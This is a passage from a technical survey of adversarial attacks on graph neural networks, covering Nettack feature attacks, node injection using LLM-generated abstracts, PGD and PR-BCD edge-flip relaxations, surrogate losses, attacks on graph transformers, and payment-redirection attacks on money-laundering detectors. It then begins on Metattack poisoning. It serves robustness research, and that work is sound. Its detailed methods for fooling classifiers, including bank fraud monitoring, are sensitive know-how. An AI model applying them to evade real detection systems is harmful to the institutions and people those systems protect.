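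The first factor in the formula depends only on the node and the second only on the word, so the most damaging word to add is the same at every node that lacks it. In the chain of papers $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the first section, the propagation weights for the prediction at $a$ are 5/12 for $a$'s own words and 1/6 for $c$'s. If the words are equally damaging, an attacker who controls only $c$ needs two and a half times as many switches for the same effect as one who controls $a$.

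These scores are exact only for a fixed competing class. Suppose the correct class leads class B by 0.3 and class C by 0.4. Each of the best words for B narrows its gap by 0.1, each of the best words for C narrows its gap by 0.25, and neither set affects the other gap. With two switches, an attacker can succeed only by using both on C. Nettack always targets the wrong class that currently has the highest score, so it would target B both times and fail. Searching separately for each wrong class, as in the previous section, avoids this mistake.

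### What ReLU changes

In a GCN with ReLU, the effects of features no longer add up. Suppose a hidden value is −0.15 before ReLU, and three words would each raise it by 0.1. The first word has no effect, because ReLU still returns zero. The second raises the output by 0.05 and the third by 0.1. Before any word is added, the gradient is zero for all three, although together they raise the output by 0.15.

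According to *A Separation Principle*, this version of the problem is hard because the damage depends nonlinearly on the feature changes and the attacker has to choose a combination of discrete changes. Either difficulty would be easier to handle without the other. With fixed edges, a GCN's scores before softmax remain linear in $X$ as long as no hidden value crosses zero. An attacker with continuous features can take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, but flipping a binary feature may push several hidden values across zero at once.

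### Edges against features

Changing edges raised Nettack's surrogate loss faster than changing features did, but the attack was strongest when Zügner and colleagues allowed both.

As a rough comparison, the new neighbour's words had a weight of 0.14 in the earlier example of a link to a poorly connected paper. If that paper has 20 words that each favour the wrong class by 0.1 on average, they contribute $0.14\times20\times0.1=0.28$, whereas the single word in the example above contributed 0.1. The new edge also reduces the weight of the target's own words.

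However, this comparison depends on how much of the budget each change uses. Zügner and colleagues count an edge flip and a word switch as one change each and give no reason for weighting them equally. In the calculation above, switching words would be more effective if one edge flip counted as three word switches. Their budget of the target's degree plus two also favours edge flips. For a paper with three citations, five edge flips can replace its whole neighbourhood, while five word switches alter only part of its abstract.

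No single exchange rate between edge changes and feature changes would suit every application. Someone writing a paper can add a word about as easily as a citation, whereas the fraudster in *The Confidence Trap* can add edges but can't change his age. Ngo and colleagues nevertheless define their budget as the same one-to-one sum. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by setting separate limits for edge flips and for nodes with changed texts. However, a text counts as one change whether the attacker replaces one word or all of them.

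Ngo and colleagues tested feature versions of five attacks on four undefended models and three citation networks. Nettack had the best average rank, 1.52, and FGA came second with 2.56. Both also led on the same networks when they changed edges. PR-BCD did better than the others against a GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but worse elsewhere. Ranks only compare attacks with one another, so they don't show whether changing a word does as much harm as changing an edge.

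On average, feature attacks succeeded against 94.85% of low-degree nodes and 11.92% of high-degree ones. A likely explanation is that, in the linear model, a node's own words have less weight in its prediction when it has more neighbours. If a node and all its neighbours have $n$ neighbours each, that weight is $1/(n+1)$. This is $1/2$ for a node with one neighbour and $1/100$ for a node with 99, so the second node would need 50 times as many equally damaging switches to move its margin by the same amount.

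### Injected nodes

An attacker who creates new nodes has to choose their edges and features. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual formulation, in which new nodes can link to existing nodes but not to each other. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker can add and how many edges each can have. Continuous features must stay between the smallest and largest values in the original feature matrix.

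A few new nodes can add many edges. In experiments on Cora, Lei and colleagues allowed 60 new nodes with up to 20 edges each, which adds 2.2% to the number of nodes but up to 22.7% to the number of edges.

In the linear model, an injected node $n$ contributes

$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{vn}\sum_i X_{ni}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy})$$

to the lead of the wrong class at target $v$, where $\hat{A}'$ includes the new edges. The first factor depends on the edges and the sum depends on the features. If $n$ has no path to the target, no choice of features has any effect. If all its features are zero, a new edge can only change the weights of other nodes. The attacker therefore can't score either choice properly without having made the other.

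Sharing one injected node among several targets creates a further conflict, since the targets may need different words. For example, a word that favours "neural networks" over "theory" helps the attack on a theory paper but hinders the attack on a neural networks paper. The attacker would do better to link each new node to targets that the same words help to misclassify.

Existing attacks usually choose edges and features one after the other. According to Lei and colleagues, TDGIA first uses the graph's structure to select edges, then optimises the features. Other attacks copy the statistics of existing features, which makes the new nodes less conspicuous but also less harmful. The first injection attack used binary features. After the 2020 KDD Cup competition, researchers moved to continuous features, sometimes with a penalty for low homophily.

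### From a feature vector to a text

Limits on the smallest and largest values still allow vectors that no text could produce. Lei and colleagues use the embedding model GTR, whose vectors all have length 1, but only some vectors of that length correspond to readable text. To test how much this matters, they built attacks that inject actual titles and abstracts into citation networks after training.

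Their first design optimises the vectors and then reconstructs texts from them with an existing inversion program. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reconstructed texts and the intended vectors was only 0.14 on Cora and 0.06 on PubMed, where 1 means the same direction. Rewarding injected nodes for resembling their neighbours raised these figures to 0.67 and 0.59, but it weakened the attack before conversion to text, and the texts remained incoherent.

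The second design uses GPT-3.5 to write abstracts intended to confuse a classifier. The prompts specify papers that differ from their neighbours, cover unrelated subjects such as sport, or could belong to every class. These texts are readable but reduce accuracy only a little. The table gives a GCN's accuracy under the most effective variant of each attack, with GTR embeddings throughout.

| Injected content | Cora | PubMed |
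|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.9% |
| Optimised vectors, no text | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| Texts reconstructed from vectors | 65.8% | 58.6% |
| Texts written from prompts | 80.8% | 75.4% |

Most of the damage that the vectors promised on Cora disappeared once the attacker had to supply a text.

The third design returns to binary features, where the conversion can be exact. The victim's features record which of 500 common words a text contains. The attack proceeds as follows:

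1. Start with every feature of the injected nodes at zero, and set a maximum number of words per node.
2. Switch on the entries with the largest gradients until each node reaches its maximum.
3. Ask a language model to write an abstract that contains the chosen words. With an open model, also block the other words on the list.
4. Check which words are missing, ask for corrections over several rounds, and keep the version that uses the most.

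On Cora, this lowered accuracy from 86.5% to about 48%. The attack did much less harm when the victim model encoded the same texts with GTR, with accuracy falling only from 87.2% to about 78%. Texts from the first design transferred even less well in the other direction, leaving a GCN with 84.9% accuracy when its features came from the word list. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim model turns text into features may therefore achieve little.

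The maximum number of words also matters. Suppose a defender cuts links between nodes whose cosine similarity is below $c$, the target uses $k$ words from the list, and the injected text may use $m$. Lei and colleagues prove that the number of words from outside the target's text can be as high as

$$\lfloor m-c\sqrt{mk}\rfloor,$$

or zero if this is negative. An average Cora text contains about 30 of the 500 words. With $m=k=30$ and $c=0.1$, the attacker can choose 27 words freely and needs only three in common with the target. Nettack-style limits on word combinations would add little here, since about 97% of word pairs in Cora had already appeared together.

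Evading the defence takes many words, which makes it harder than the formula suggests. To reduce accuracy by 10% against such a defence on Cora and Citeseer, the attack needed about as many words as the real text with the most words, or more. On Cora, that is roughly 85. The language models left out more of the required words as the list grew, and the attack on an undefended GCN was strongest at around 50 words.

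A defender can also ignore the neighbours and classify each node from its own text alone, so injected nodes cannot affect the result. On PubMed, a language model classified 89.8% of papers correctly this way. On Cora, the same approach reached only 67.9%, compared with 78.6% when the model was also given the neighbouring texts.

Lei and colleagues (2025) decided against word-level changes because these transferred poorly between models. Instead, they used a language model to replace the whole texts of 40% of the test nodes in evasion and 80% of the training nodes in poisoning. With their data split, each comes to 8% of all the texts in a graph. They deliberately made the attacks this strong because, under weak attacks, models mostly rank by their accuracy on clean data.

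Poisoning Citeseer reduced accuracy by 25% for a language model fine-tuned with a paper and its neighbours as input, but by only 5% to 10% for most graph neural networks. These networks could still use the original texts of the unlabelled papers.

In the evasion tests, an ordinary GCN held up comparatively well, while GNNGuard, which filters edges by similarity, did badly despite being among the best defences against edge changes. This is probably because a paper whose text has been replaced no longer resembles its real neighbours, so GNNGuard discards the links that could have corrected the prediction.

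## Turning edge flips into probabilities

In a greedy search, each flip is final. An attacker can instead give every possible flip a number between 0 and 1, adjust all the numbers together over many gradient steps, and decide only at the end which flips to make. Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked GCNs this way in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019), treating each number as the probability of making that flip.

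### The relaxed problem

Let $S$ be a symmetric matrix in which $S_{uv}=1$ means that the attacker flips the edge between $u$ and $v$. The changed graph is

$$A' = A + C\circ S,\qquad C_{uv}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } u \text{ and } v \text{ have no edge}\\ -1 & \text{if they have one,}\end{cases}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The relaxation lets each entry of $S$ take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 gives an absent edge a weight of 0.3 and lowers an existing edge's weight to 0.7. The GCN formula accepts such weights without modification, since a node's degree simply becomes the sum of the weights of its edges.

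If $s$ lists the values for all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, the budget becomes $\sum_i s_i\le\Delta$, a limit on the expected number of flips. The attack then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every $s_i$, and move each value a little in the direction that does more harm.
2. Project the values back onto the budget, and repeat both steps for a fixed number of rounds.
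3. Make each flip at random with probability $s_i$, independently of the others. Do this 20 times.
4. Discard the draws that exceed the budget, run the model on the rest, and keep the most harmful one.

This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Xu and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds, with steps that shrank over time.

PGD updates all the values at once, so it can find combinations that greedy search misses. In the earlier example with $u$ and $x$, both derivatives were zero because neither edge was present. If both weights start at 0.01 instead, each derivative is about −0.05, so a PGD step raises both weights, and each derivative grows in magnitude as the other weight increases. On a real graph, though, thousands of other candidates with larger gradients would compete for the same budget.

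### Projecting onto the budget

A gradient step can push values below 0 or above 1, and it usually pushes their total above the budget. The projection replaces them with the allowed values that give the smallest sum of squared changes. Xu and colleagues proved that these can be found by subtracting the same number $\mu$ from every value, then replacing negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. If the total after these replacements is within the budget without any subtraction, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise, $\mu$ is chosen so that the total equals the budget.

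Suppose three flips have the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the budget is 1. The total of 1.8 is too high by 0.8, so subtracting $\mu=0.8/3\approx0.267$ from each value gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.033. With millions of values, some of which reach 0 or 1, a program finds $\mu$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Twenty halvings shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length.

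The subtraction makes the flips compete. A flip's probability falls unless its gradient adds at least as much as the projection subtracts, so weak candidates drop to zero.

The expected number of flips under the projected values is within the budget, but a single draw may exceed it. In the example, a draw makes no flips and leaves the budget unused with probability $0.367\times0.667\times0.967\approx24\%$. It makes exactly one flip with probability 53%. The remaining 23% of draws make two or three flips, so the attacker has to discard them. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the $\Delta$ most probable flips, which guarantees at least one valid candidate. Here, that is the flip with probability 0.633.

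### What is lost in rounding

A fractional graph can suggest more damage than any real graph allows. Suppose the model averages once over a node and its neighbours, and two isolated nodes each have a score of 1. The attacker can link each of them to a different node that scores −3, with a total budget of one flip. If a link has weight $w$, the margin of the node under attack is

$$\frac{1-3w}{1+w},$$

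which is negative for any $w$ above one third. By giving each link a weight of 0.5, the relaxed attack stays within its budget and misclassifies both nodes, with margins of −0.33. A real attacker with one flip can misclassify only one of them.

The relaxed problem includes every real set of flips as a special case, so its global optimum is at least as harmful as the best real attack. Finding that optimum would give an upper limit on the possible damage, but a neural network's loss is not a convex function of the edge weights, so gradient steps may stop at a local optimum. The relaxed result therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the error that the relaxation introduces.

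### The 2019 results and the min-max attack

Xu and colleagues also considered a min-max version, in which the attacker looks for changes that remain harmful when the model adjusts its weights in response. In each round, the model takes some training steps on the current fractional graph (20 in the experiments), and the attacker then takes one projected step against the updated model. The attacker's step treats the model's weights as fixed, whereas the meta-gradient attacks in the next section differentiate through the training.

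The table shows the percentage of test nodes misclassified when attackers could make at most 5% as many edge flips as the graph had edges. The greedy attack also targets a fixed model, and Metattack is a meta-gradient attack. "Retrained" refers to the model that the min-max procedure produces.

| Attack | Fixed model: Cora | Citeseer | Retrained model: Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
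| DICE (random) | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | 27.8 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Min-max, Carlini–Wagner loss | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

Against a fixed model, PGD produced an error rate one to three percentage points higher than the greedy attack did. Against the retrained model, the min-max attack was slightly more effective than Metattack on Cora and slightly less effective on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues caution that this second comparison is not quite fair, because their retraining may produce poor weights that add errors beyond those caused by the attack.

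They also used adversarial training, which here meant training a GCN on graphs that PGD had changed. Under a 5% attack on Cora, this reduced the error rate from 28.0% to 22.0%. The benefit almost disappeared when the attacker had twice the budget assumed in training, with an error rate of 32.1% compared with 32.7% for an ordinary GCN.

### Choosing what to maximise

Geisler and colleagues compared several surrogate losses for global attacks. Let $z_c$ be a node's score for class $c$ before softmax, $p_y$ the probability of its correct class $y$, and $\ell = z_y-\max_{c\ne y}z_c$ the lead of the correct class. Four of the losses are:

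- **Cross-entropy:** $-\ln p_y$.
- **Carlini–Wagner loss:** $\min(-\ell,\,0)$, which comes from attacks on image classifiers and stops rising when the node is misclassified.
- **Masked cross-entropy:** the average of $-\ln p_y$ over only those nodes that the model still classifies correctly.
- **Tanh margin:** $\tanh(-\ell)$, which is nearly flat when the lead is large in either direction.

The gradient of each loss shows which nodes the attack focuses on. The table shows how fast each loss rises as $z_y$ falls, for three nodes in a two-class problem. The values for masked cross-entropy omit the division by the number of correctly classified nodes, which affects all of those nodes equally.

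| Loss | Badly misclassified ($\ell=-3$) | Barely correct ($\ell=0.5$) | Confidently correct ($\ell=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the largest gradient to the node that is already misclassified. The Carlini–Wagner loss ignores that node but gives equal gradients to the other two, so an attack can spend its whole budget on confident predictions without changing any of them. With a budget of 1% of the edges on PubMed, Geisler and colleagues found that attacks using cross-entropy spent much of their budget on misclassified nodes, while those using the tanh margin concentrated on nodes close to the decision boundary.

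They state two conditions for a good global loss $\mathcal{L}'$, where $\psi$ is the classification margin in probabilities:

$$\text{(I)}\quad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_y}=0\ \text{ if }\psi<0,\qquad\qquad \text{(II)}\quad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_y}\bigg|_{\psi_0}<\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}'}{\partial z_y}\bigg|_{\psi_1}\ \text{ if }0<\psi_0<\psi_1.$$

Condition I removes any reward for attacking a node that is already misclassified. Condition II makes the gradient more negative for nodes closer to the boundary, so the attack favours them. Cross-entropy violates condition I, and the Carlini–Wagner loss violates condition II. Masked cross-entropy meets both conditions with two classes, but only approximately with more.

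A proposition in the paper says that attacking nodes in the order given by such a loss causes the largest possible number of errors, under two assumptions:

- The receptive fields of the attacked nodes do not overlap, so the attacker can deal with each node separately.
- The number of flips that a node requires depends only on its margin, and increases with it.

If four correct nodes require 1, 2, 2 and 4 flips and the budget is 5, attacking the nodes with the smallest margins first gives three errors, while starting with the node with the largest margin gives two. An exchange argument proves that smallest-first is optimal. If a plan includes a node with a larger margin and leaves out one with a smaller margin, swapping them uses no more flips and causes just as many errors.

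The assumption about margins is reasonable for the easiest targets. On Cora-ML, a single flip was enough to change the prediction for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins. The assumption of separate receptive fields is less realistic, because every undirected edge affects the nodes at both ends and often their neighbours too. The proposition also covers only the choice of nodes, so the attacker still has to find the flips that change each prediction.

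Masked cross-entropy works well in a greedy attack but can make PGD oscillate. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient is zero, but the projection keeps subtracting $\mu$ from the flips that caused the error. In the example above, a link of weight 0.35 is enough to misclassify a node. If the projection lowers it to 0.32, the prediction is correct again, the gradient returns, and the cycle repeats. The tanh margin still rewards the attack slightly after the prediction changes, so PGD moves the node a safer distance past the boundary. Geisler and colleagues therefore also give a relaxed pair of conditions, under which a loss must level off for badly misclassified nodes but favour nodes close to the boundary on either side.

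The choice of loss made a large difference in practice. The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after an attack with a budget of 10% of the edges. Its accuracy before the attack was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Replacing cross-entropy with masked cross-entropy doubled the damage from the greedy attack. PGD was slightly stronger than greedy search when both used cross-entropy, as in the 2019 results, but slightly weaker when each used its best loss. PGD's early advantage on GCNs may therefore have depended on the loss.

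No loss was best in every test. Geisler and colleagues used PGD to find changes that attack a GCN, then applied them to a model with their own defence. That model's accuracy was 74.5% with cross-entropy and 75.8% with the tanh margin. With larger budgets, a loss that put more weight on confident nodes sometimes did best, probably because the attacker could then make enough changes to get those nodes misclassified.

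### One random block at a time

PGD stores a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues report that this kind of attack needs about 20 GB on PubMed, where the full adjacency matrix takes only 1.56 GB, and would need around 1 TB on arXiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers. On their two largest graphs, the full matrix alone is impossible to store, though a list of the existing edges remains manageable.

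| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

The final answer contains at most $\Delta$ flips, so nearly all the entries that PGD stores end up as zero. Projected randomised block coordinate descent, or PR-BCD, takes advantage of this by working on only $b$ candidates at a time:

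1. Pick $b$ pairs of nodes at random and give each a flip probability close to zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute gradients for the $b$ candidates only.
3. Take a gradient step and project the probabilities onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Keep the promising candidates and replace the others with new random pairs. If no more than half the probabilities are above zero, replace all the zeros. Otherwise, replace the lower half.
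5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing candidates and refine the remaining block with smaller steps.
6. Return to the probabilities from the round with the highest loss, and sample the flips from them.

The attack needs memory proportional to $b$, in addition to what the model needs, and $b$ has to be larger than the budget. On arXiv, with blocks of 10 million candidates, the attack used about 4.3 GB. The paper reports that training and attacking a model on arXiv takes less than two minutes, but its appendix lists 1.55 seconds per round, which would be about 13 minutes for the attack's 500 rounds. Either time is practical on one graphics card.

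The search covers only a small fraction of the node pairs in a large graph. Products has about three trillion pairs. Even if PR-BCD replaced its entire block of 10 million pairs in each of the 400 rounds before refinement, it would examine 4 billion, or 0.13%. This can work only if harmful flips are common enough for random blocks to contain plenty of them, and the results suggest that they are. A number of flips equal to about 2% of the graph's edges, which is still more than a million, was enough to push accuracy on Products below 60%, roughly what a network achieves without using the edges.

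When Geisler and colleagues attacked a GCN directly on Cora-ML, PR-BCD reduced its accuracy from 82.7% to 79.2% with a budget of 1% of the edges, 70.4% with 5%, 63.5% with 10% and 47.8% with 25%. A later evolutionary search reduced accuracy more than PR-BCD did.

#### The greedy version

GR-BCD also draws random blocks, but it flips edges in every round instead of adjusting probabilities. With a budget of 1,000 flips and 500 rounds, it would flip the two candidates with the strongest gradients in each block. It has no step size to tune, and its block can be smaller than the total budget. Its weakness is that it rarely reverses a flip.

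Against an ordinary GCN, this weakness does not matter much. The table shows accuracy on Cora-ML after attacks with a 10% budget, each computed directly on the model under attack. GDC is a preprocessing step that replaces the original links with weights based on random walks. The Soft Median, the defence by Geisler and colleagues, gives less weight to neighbours whose values are far from the median.

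| Model | No attack | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| GCN with GDC | 84.2% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Soft Median with GDC | 82.4% | 74.9% | 69.0% |

PR-BCD did nearly six points more damage to each of the other two models. Geisler and colleagues conclude that for a GCN, the gradient on the unchanged graph already predicts very well which flips will work. The relaxed search helps more when that gradient is less reliable, because it can revise its choices.

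#### Targeted attacks on 111 million nodes

PR-BCD can also attack a single node by drawing candidates only from node pairs that include it. Unlike Nettack and SGA, PR-BCD doesn't need a linear surrogate. On Cora-ML, with a budget of half the target's degree, it succeeded against a GCN 65% of the time, compared with 51% for SGA. On arXiv, with a budget of a quarter of the degree, the success rates were 92% for PR-BCD and 58% for SGA.

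At 100 million nodes, running the model itself becomes difficult, because several rounds of averaging may bring in a large part of the graph. For Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues therefore attacked PPRGo, which combines information from other nodes in a single weighted sum. The weights are personalised PageRank scores, which measure how often a random walk visits each node if it regularly returns to the target.

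These scores come from the inverse of a matrix as large as the graph, and recomputing that inverse for each set of flips would normally be impractical. But the attack changes only one row of the matrix, so the new inverse can be computed from the old one with the Sherman–Morrison formula. PPRGo also keeps only the $k$ largest scores for each node. As a result, the computing resources needed for the attack depend on $b$ and $k$ instead of the number of nodes, and the attack on Papers100M used less than 3 GB of memory.

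With a budget of edge flips equal to a quarter of the target node's degree, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against ordinary PPRGo and about 30% of the time against a version with the Soft Median.

### Per-node budgets

PR-BCD has only a total budget. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced LR-BCD, a global attack that enforces per-node budgets as well. If $p_{uv}$ is the probability of flipping the edge between $u$ and $v$, the relaxed constraints are

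$$\sum_v p_{uv}\le\Delta_u\ \text{ for every node } u,\qquad \sum_{u<v}p_{uv}\le\Delta.$$

When each node has its own budget, subtracting one number from every probability no longer gives the nearest allowed values. Suppose each node has a budget of one flip, and the flips $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$ and $d$–$e$ have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The total at $a$ is 1.6, so its two flips have to fall by 0.3 each, to 0.6 and 0.4, while $d$–$e$ can stay at 0.8. On a connected graph, the constraints also affect one another because each flip counts towards the budgets of both its nodes. Lowering $a$–$b$, for example, makes room for another flip at $b$.

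### Models that cannot read half an edge

All these attacks rely on a model that gives a sensible output for an edge of weight 0.5, but graph transformers often do not give one. In these models, every node can draw information from every other node, using weights called attention, and the graph's edges enter through additional inputs called positional encodings. Graphormer, for example, learns one number for each possible distance between two nodes, counted in whole steps, so it has no number for a distance of 2.5.

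*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch et al., 2024) builds relaxed versions of five graph transformers. Each relaxed model should give the same output as the original on any ordinary graph, change its output continuously as edge weights change, and not need much more computation to run. The output also has to be differentiable almost everywhere, which allows isolated kinks like the one in ReLU.

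For Graphormer's node degrees, the relaxation interpolates between the encodings of neighbouring integer degrees. A node of degree 2.3 gets 70% of the encoding for degree 2 and 30% of the encoding for degree 3. For distances, the relaxation treats an edge of weight $w$ as having length $1/w$, finds the shortest path and interpolates again. An edge of weight 1 has length 1 and an edge of weight 0.1 has length 10, so an unlikely edge barely affects the distances.

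With this choice, the gradient through the distance can be zero even when adding a link would shorten the path. Suppose two nodes are three steps apart and the attacker adds a direct link between them. The link changes their distance only when its length falls below 3, which requires a weight above one third. At lower weights, only other parts of the model, such as the degree encodings, can guide the search towards the link.

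Other models required different changes:

- **Attention that depends on links.** SAN, the Spectral Attention Network, uses separate attention for linked and unlinked pairs. The relaxed version includes every pair in both, and multiplies its contribution by the probability that it belongs there. At probabilities of 0 and 1, this is the original model. The same method works for the local attention in another model, Polynormer.
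- **Encodings from eigenvectors.** SAN and a model called GPS describe each node's position by eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. An eigenvector can reverse its sign without any change to the graph, and its gradient is unstable when two eigenvalues are close together. Foth and colleagues therefore approximate the effect of a change $\delta L$ in the Laplacian. If $u_i$ is the original eigenvector, its eigenvalue changes by about $u_i^{\mathsf T}\,\delta L\,u_i$.
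- **Encodings from random walks.** GRIT uses the probabilities of moving between nodes in a given number of steps. These already vary smoothly with the edge weights, so the model needed no special treatment.

The eigenvector approximation is exact only for the original graph. After several real flips, the relaxed model may no longer match the actual one, so it does not meet the first requirement.

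Foth and colleagues also simulated attacks on a model that uses trees of retweets to decide whether a news story is fake. The attacks add users from other trees in the dataset, so the new users' features are real. In this setting, nodes as well as edges can be partly present. If a new user is linked to two existing ones with probability 0.5 each, the relaxed model includes the new user with weight $1-0.5\times0.5=0.75$.

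In some of these tests, changing 2% of the edges halved a transformer's accuracy. On a dataset of discussion threads without node features, the attacks reduced most models' accuracy to almost zero, though this took budgets of up to 80% of the edges. Random search with the same number of model evaluations had little effect there, which is good evidence that the relaxed gradients contain useful information.

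An attack designed for a specific model is not always the most damaging one. Against SAN on the discussion threads, changes computed on a GCN did more damage than the attack designed for SAN, possibly because of noise from the eigenvector approximation. Changes computed on one transformer also sometimes did more damage to another than that model's own attack. When this happens, the model's own attack has missed a more damaging set of changes within the budget.

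### Several payments between the same accounts

The relaxation also needs a different form when two nodes can have several edges between them. In a network of bank transfers, for example, each payment is a separate edge with its own amount and time. An entry in an adjacency matrix can count the payments between two accounts but cannot represent a change to just one of them.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) uses an incidence matrix instead, with a row for each account and a column for each payment. Each column contains −1 for the sender, +1 for the receiver and 0 for every other account. The attacker can redirect payments to new receivers but cannot add or delete them. The variables in the relaxed attack are the probability $p_j$ of redirecting payment $j$ and the probabilities $Q_{ji}$ of choosing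 each account $i$ as its new receiver. The entry for the original receiver becomes $1-p_j$, and the entry for account $i$ becomes $p_jQ_{ji}$.

For example, if $p_j$ is 0.25 and the three possible new receivers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the original receiver's entry is 0.75 and the new receivers' entries are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05. Only $p$ counts towards the budget, so the projection applies to $p$ alone. To produce a real graph, the attack first draws which payments to redirect and then draws a new receiver for each.

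Some models also use the largest or smallest value among a node's incoming messages, which doesn't vary smoothly with the incidence matrix. Heijmans and colleagues use smooth approximations of these values during the search and the exact values for the final graph.

A network with 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments has roughly 400 million combinations of payment and receiver, so the attack, like PR-BCD, works on a random block of payments, with a random set of possible receivers for each.

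Heijmans and colleagues also try to keep the attack plausible by penalising changes in the number of cycles of two or three payments, which can be signs of money laundering. With a small penalty, the cycle counts stayed much closer to their original values, and the attack lost less than one percentage point of its effect. A larger penalty weakened the attack without much further benefit. They acknowledge that a bank monitoring anything other than these two counts could still detect the changes.

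Performance was measured by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds rare cases without raising too many false alarms. A perfect score is 100%. On artificial networks in which the model looked for 11 patterns, such as cycles of different lengths, redirecting 10% of payments reduced the average score from 99% to 80%. Scores for cycles of five and six payments fell from nearly perfect to below 60%.

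Part of that drop may come from correct predictions. Redirecting a payment can break a cycle, and a model that then stops predicting the cycle is correct for the new graph. The attack's objective compares predictions with the original labels, so it also rewards changes that make those labels wrong.

A second test, on simulated bank data, avoids this problem. The attacker could redirect only illegal payments, and only to accounts already involved in crime, so the payments remained illegal. Redirecting up to 5% of them reduced PR-AUC by less than 5% of its original value. Redirecting up to half reduced it by as much as a fifth, much more than random redirection did. Fine-tuning the model on attacked graphs limited the damage to about what random redirection causes, with little effect on performance on the original data.

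## Attacks on models that are trained after the change

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker searches against a model whose weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the victim trains on the changed graph, so every flip can also change the weights.

### A search with training inside it

With only edges changing, the attacker's problem has two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A',X)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A',X)\big).$$

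At the outer level, the attacker chooses a set of flips within the budget, and the inner level trains the model on the modified graph. To score a single flip exactly, the attacker would have to make it, train a model from scratch and measure the damage. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million possible flips, so at one second per training run, choosing the first flip alone would take 46 days.

The problem arises naturally in transductive learning, because the papers the model will later classify are already in the graph during training. A false citation added before training affects both the weights and the graph the model uses for its predictions. In inductive learning, the model has to classify nodes that arrive only after training, so an attacker can wait and attack a fixed model instead. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore associates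 poisoning mainly with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning.

In a poisoning attack, an edge can also harm predictions for nodes far from it. Suppose a model averages the values of a node and its neighbours once and multiplies the average by a single weight $\theta$, and a positive score means the correct class. A test node and the only labelled node belong to the same class, and each has the value 1 and no neighbours. Training starts at $\theta=0$ and takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy with a learning rate of 2, which makes $\theta$ equal to the labelled node's average. On the original graph, $\theta$ is therefore 1 and the test node scores 1.

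If the attacker links the labelled node to a node with the value −3, the labelled node's average becomes $(1-3)/2=-1$. Training then gives $\theta=-1$, and the model misclassifies the test node, although the new edge is far from it. An attacker who scored this edge on the original trained model would find that it had no effect on the test node.

If the edge has weight $w$, the test node's score after training is $(1-3w)/(1+w)$. The derivative at $w=0$ is −4, which has the right sign but is twice the true change of −2 from adding the edge. A derivative that accounts for the effect of training is called a meta-gradient.

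### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, compute meta-gradients for every pair of nodes at once. Their attack, Metattack, uses a linear surrogate like Nettack's but retrains it after every flip. Each training step is differentiable, so the attacker can write out the whole sequence of steps and differentiate through it, a technique known as unrolling. With a learning rate of $\alpha$ and $T$ steps of gradient descent,

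$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A),\qquad
\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

The first term of the derivative is the ordinary gradient for a model with fixed weights. The second adds the effect of each edge on the weights. To find $d\theta_T/dA$, the attacker differentiates the training rule one step at a time:

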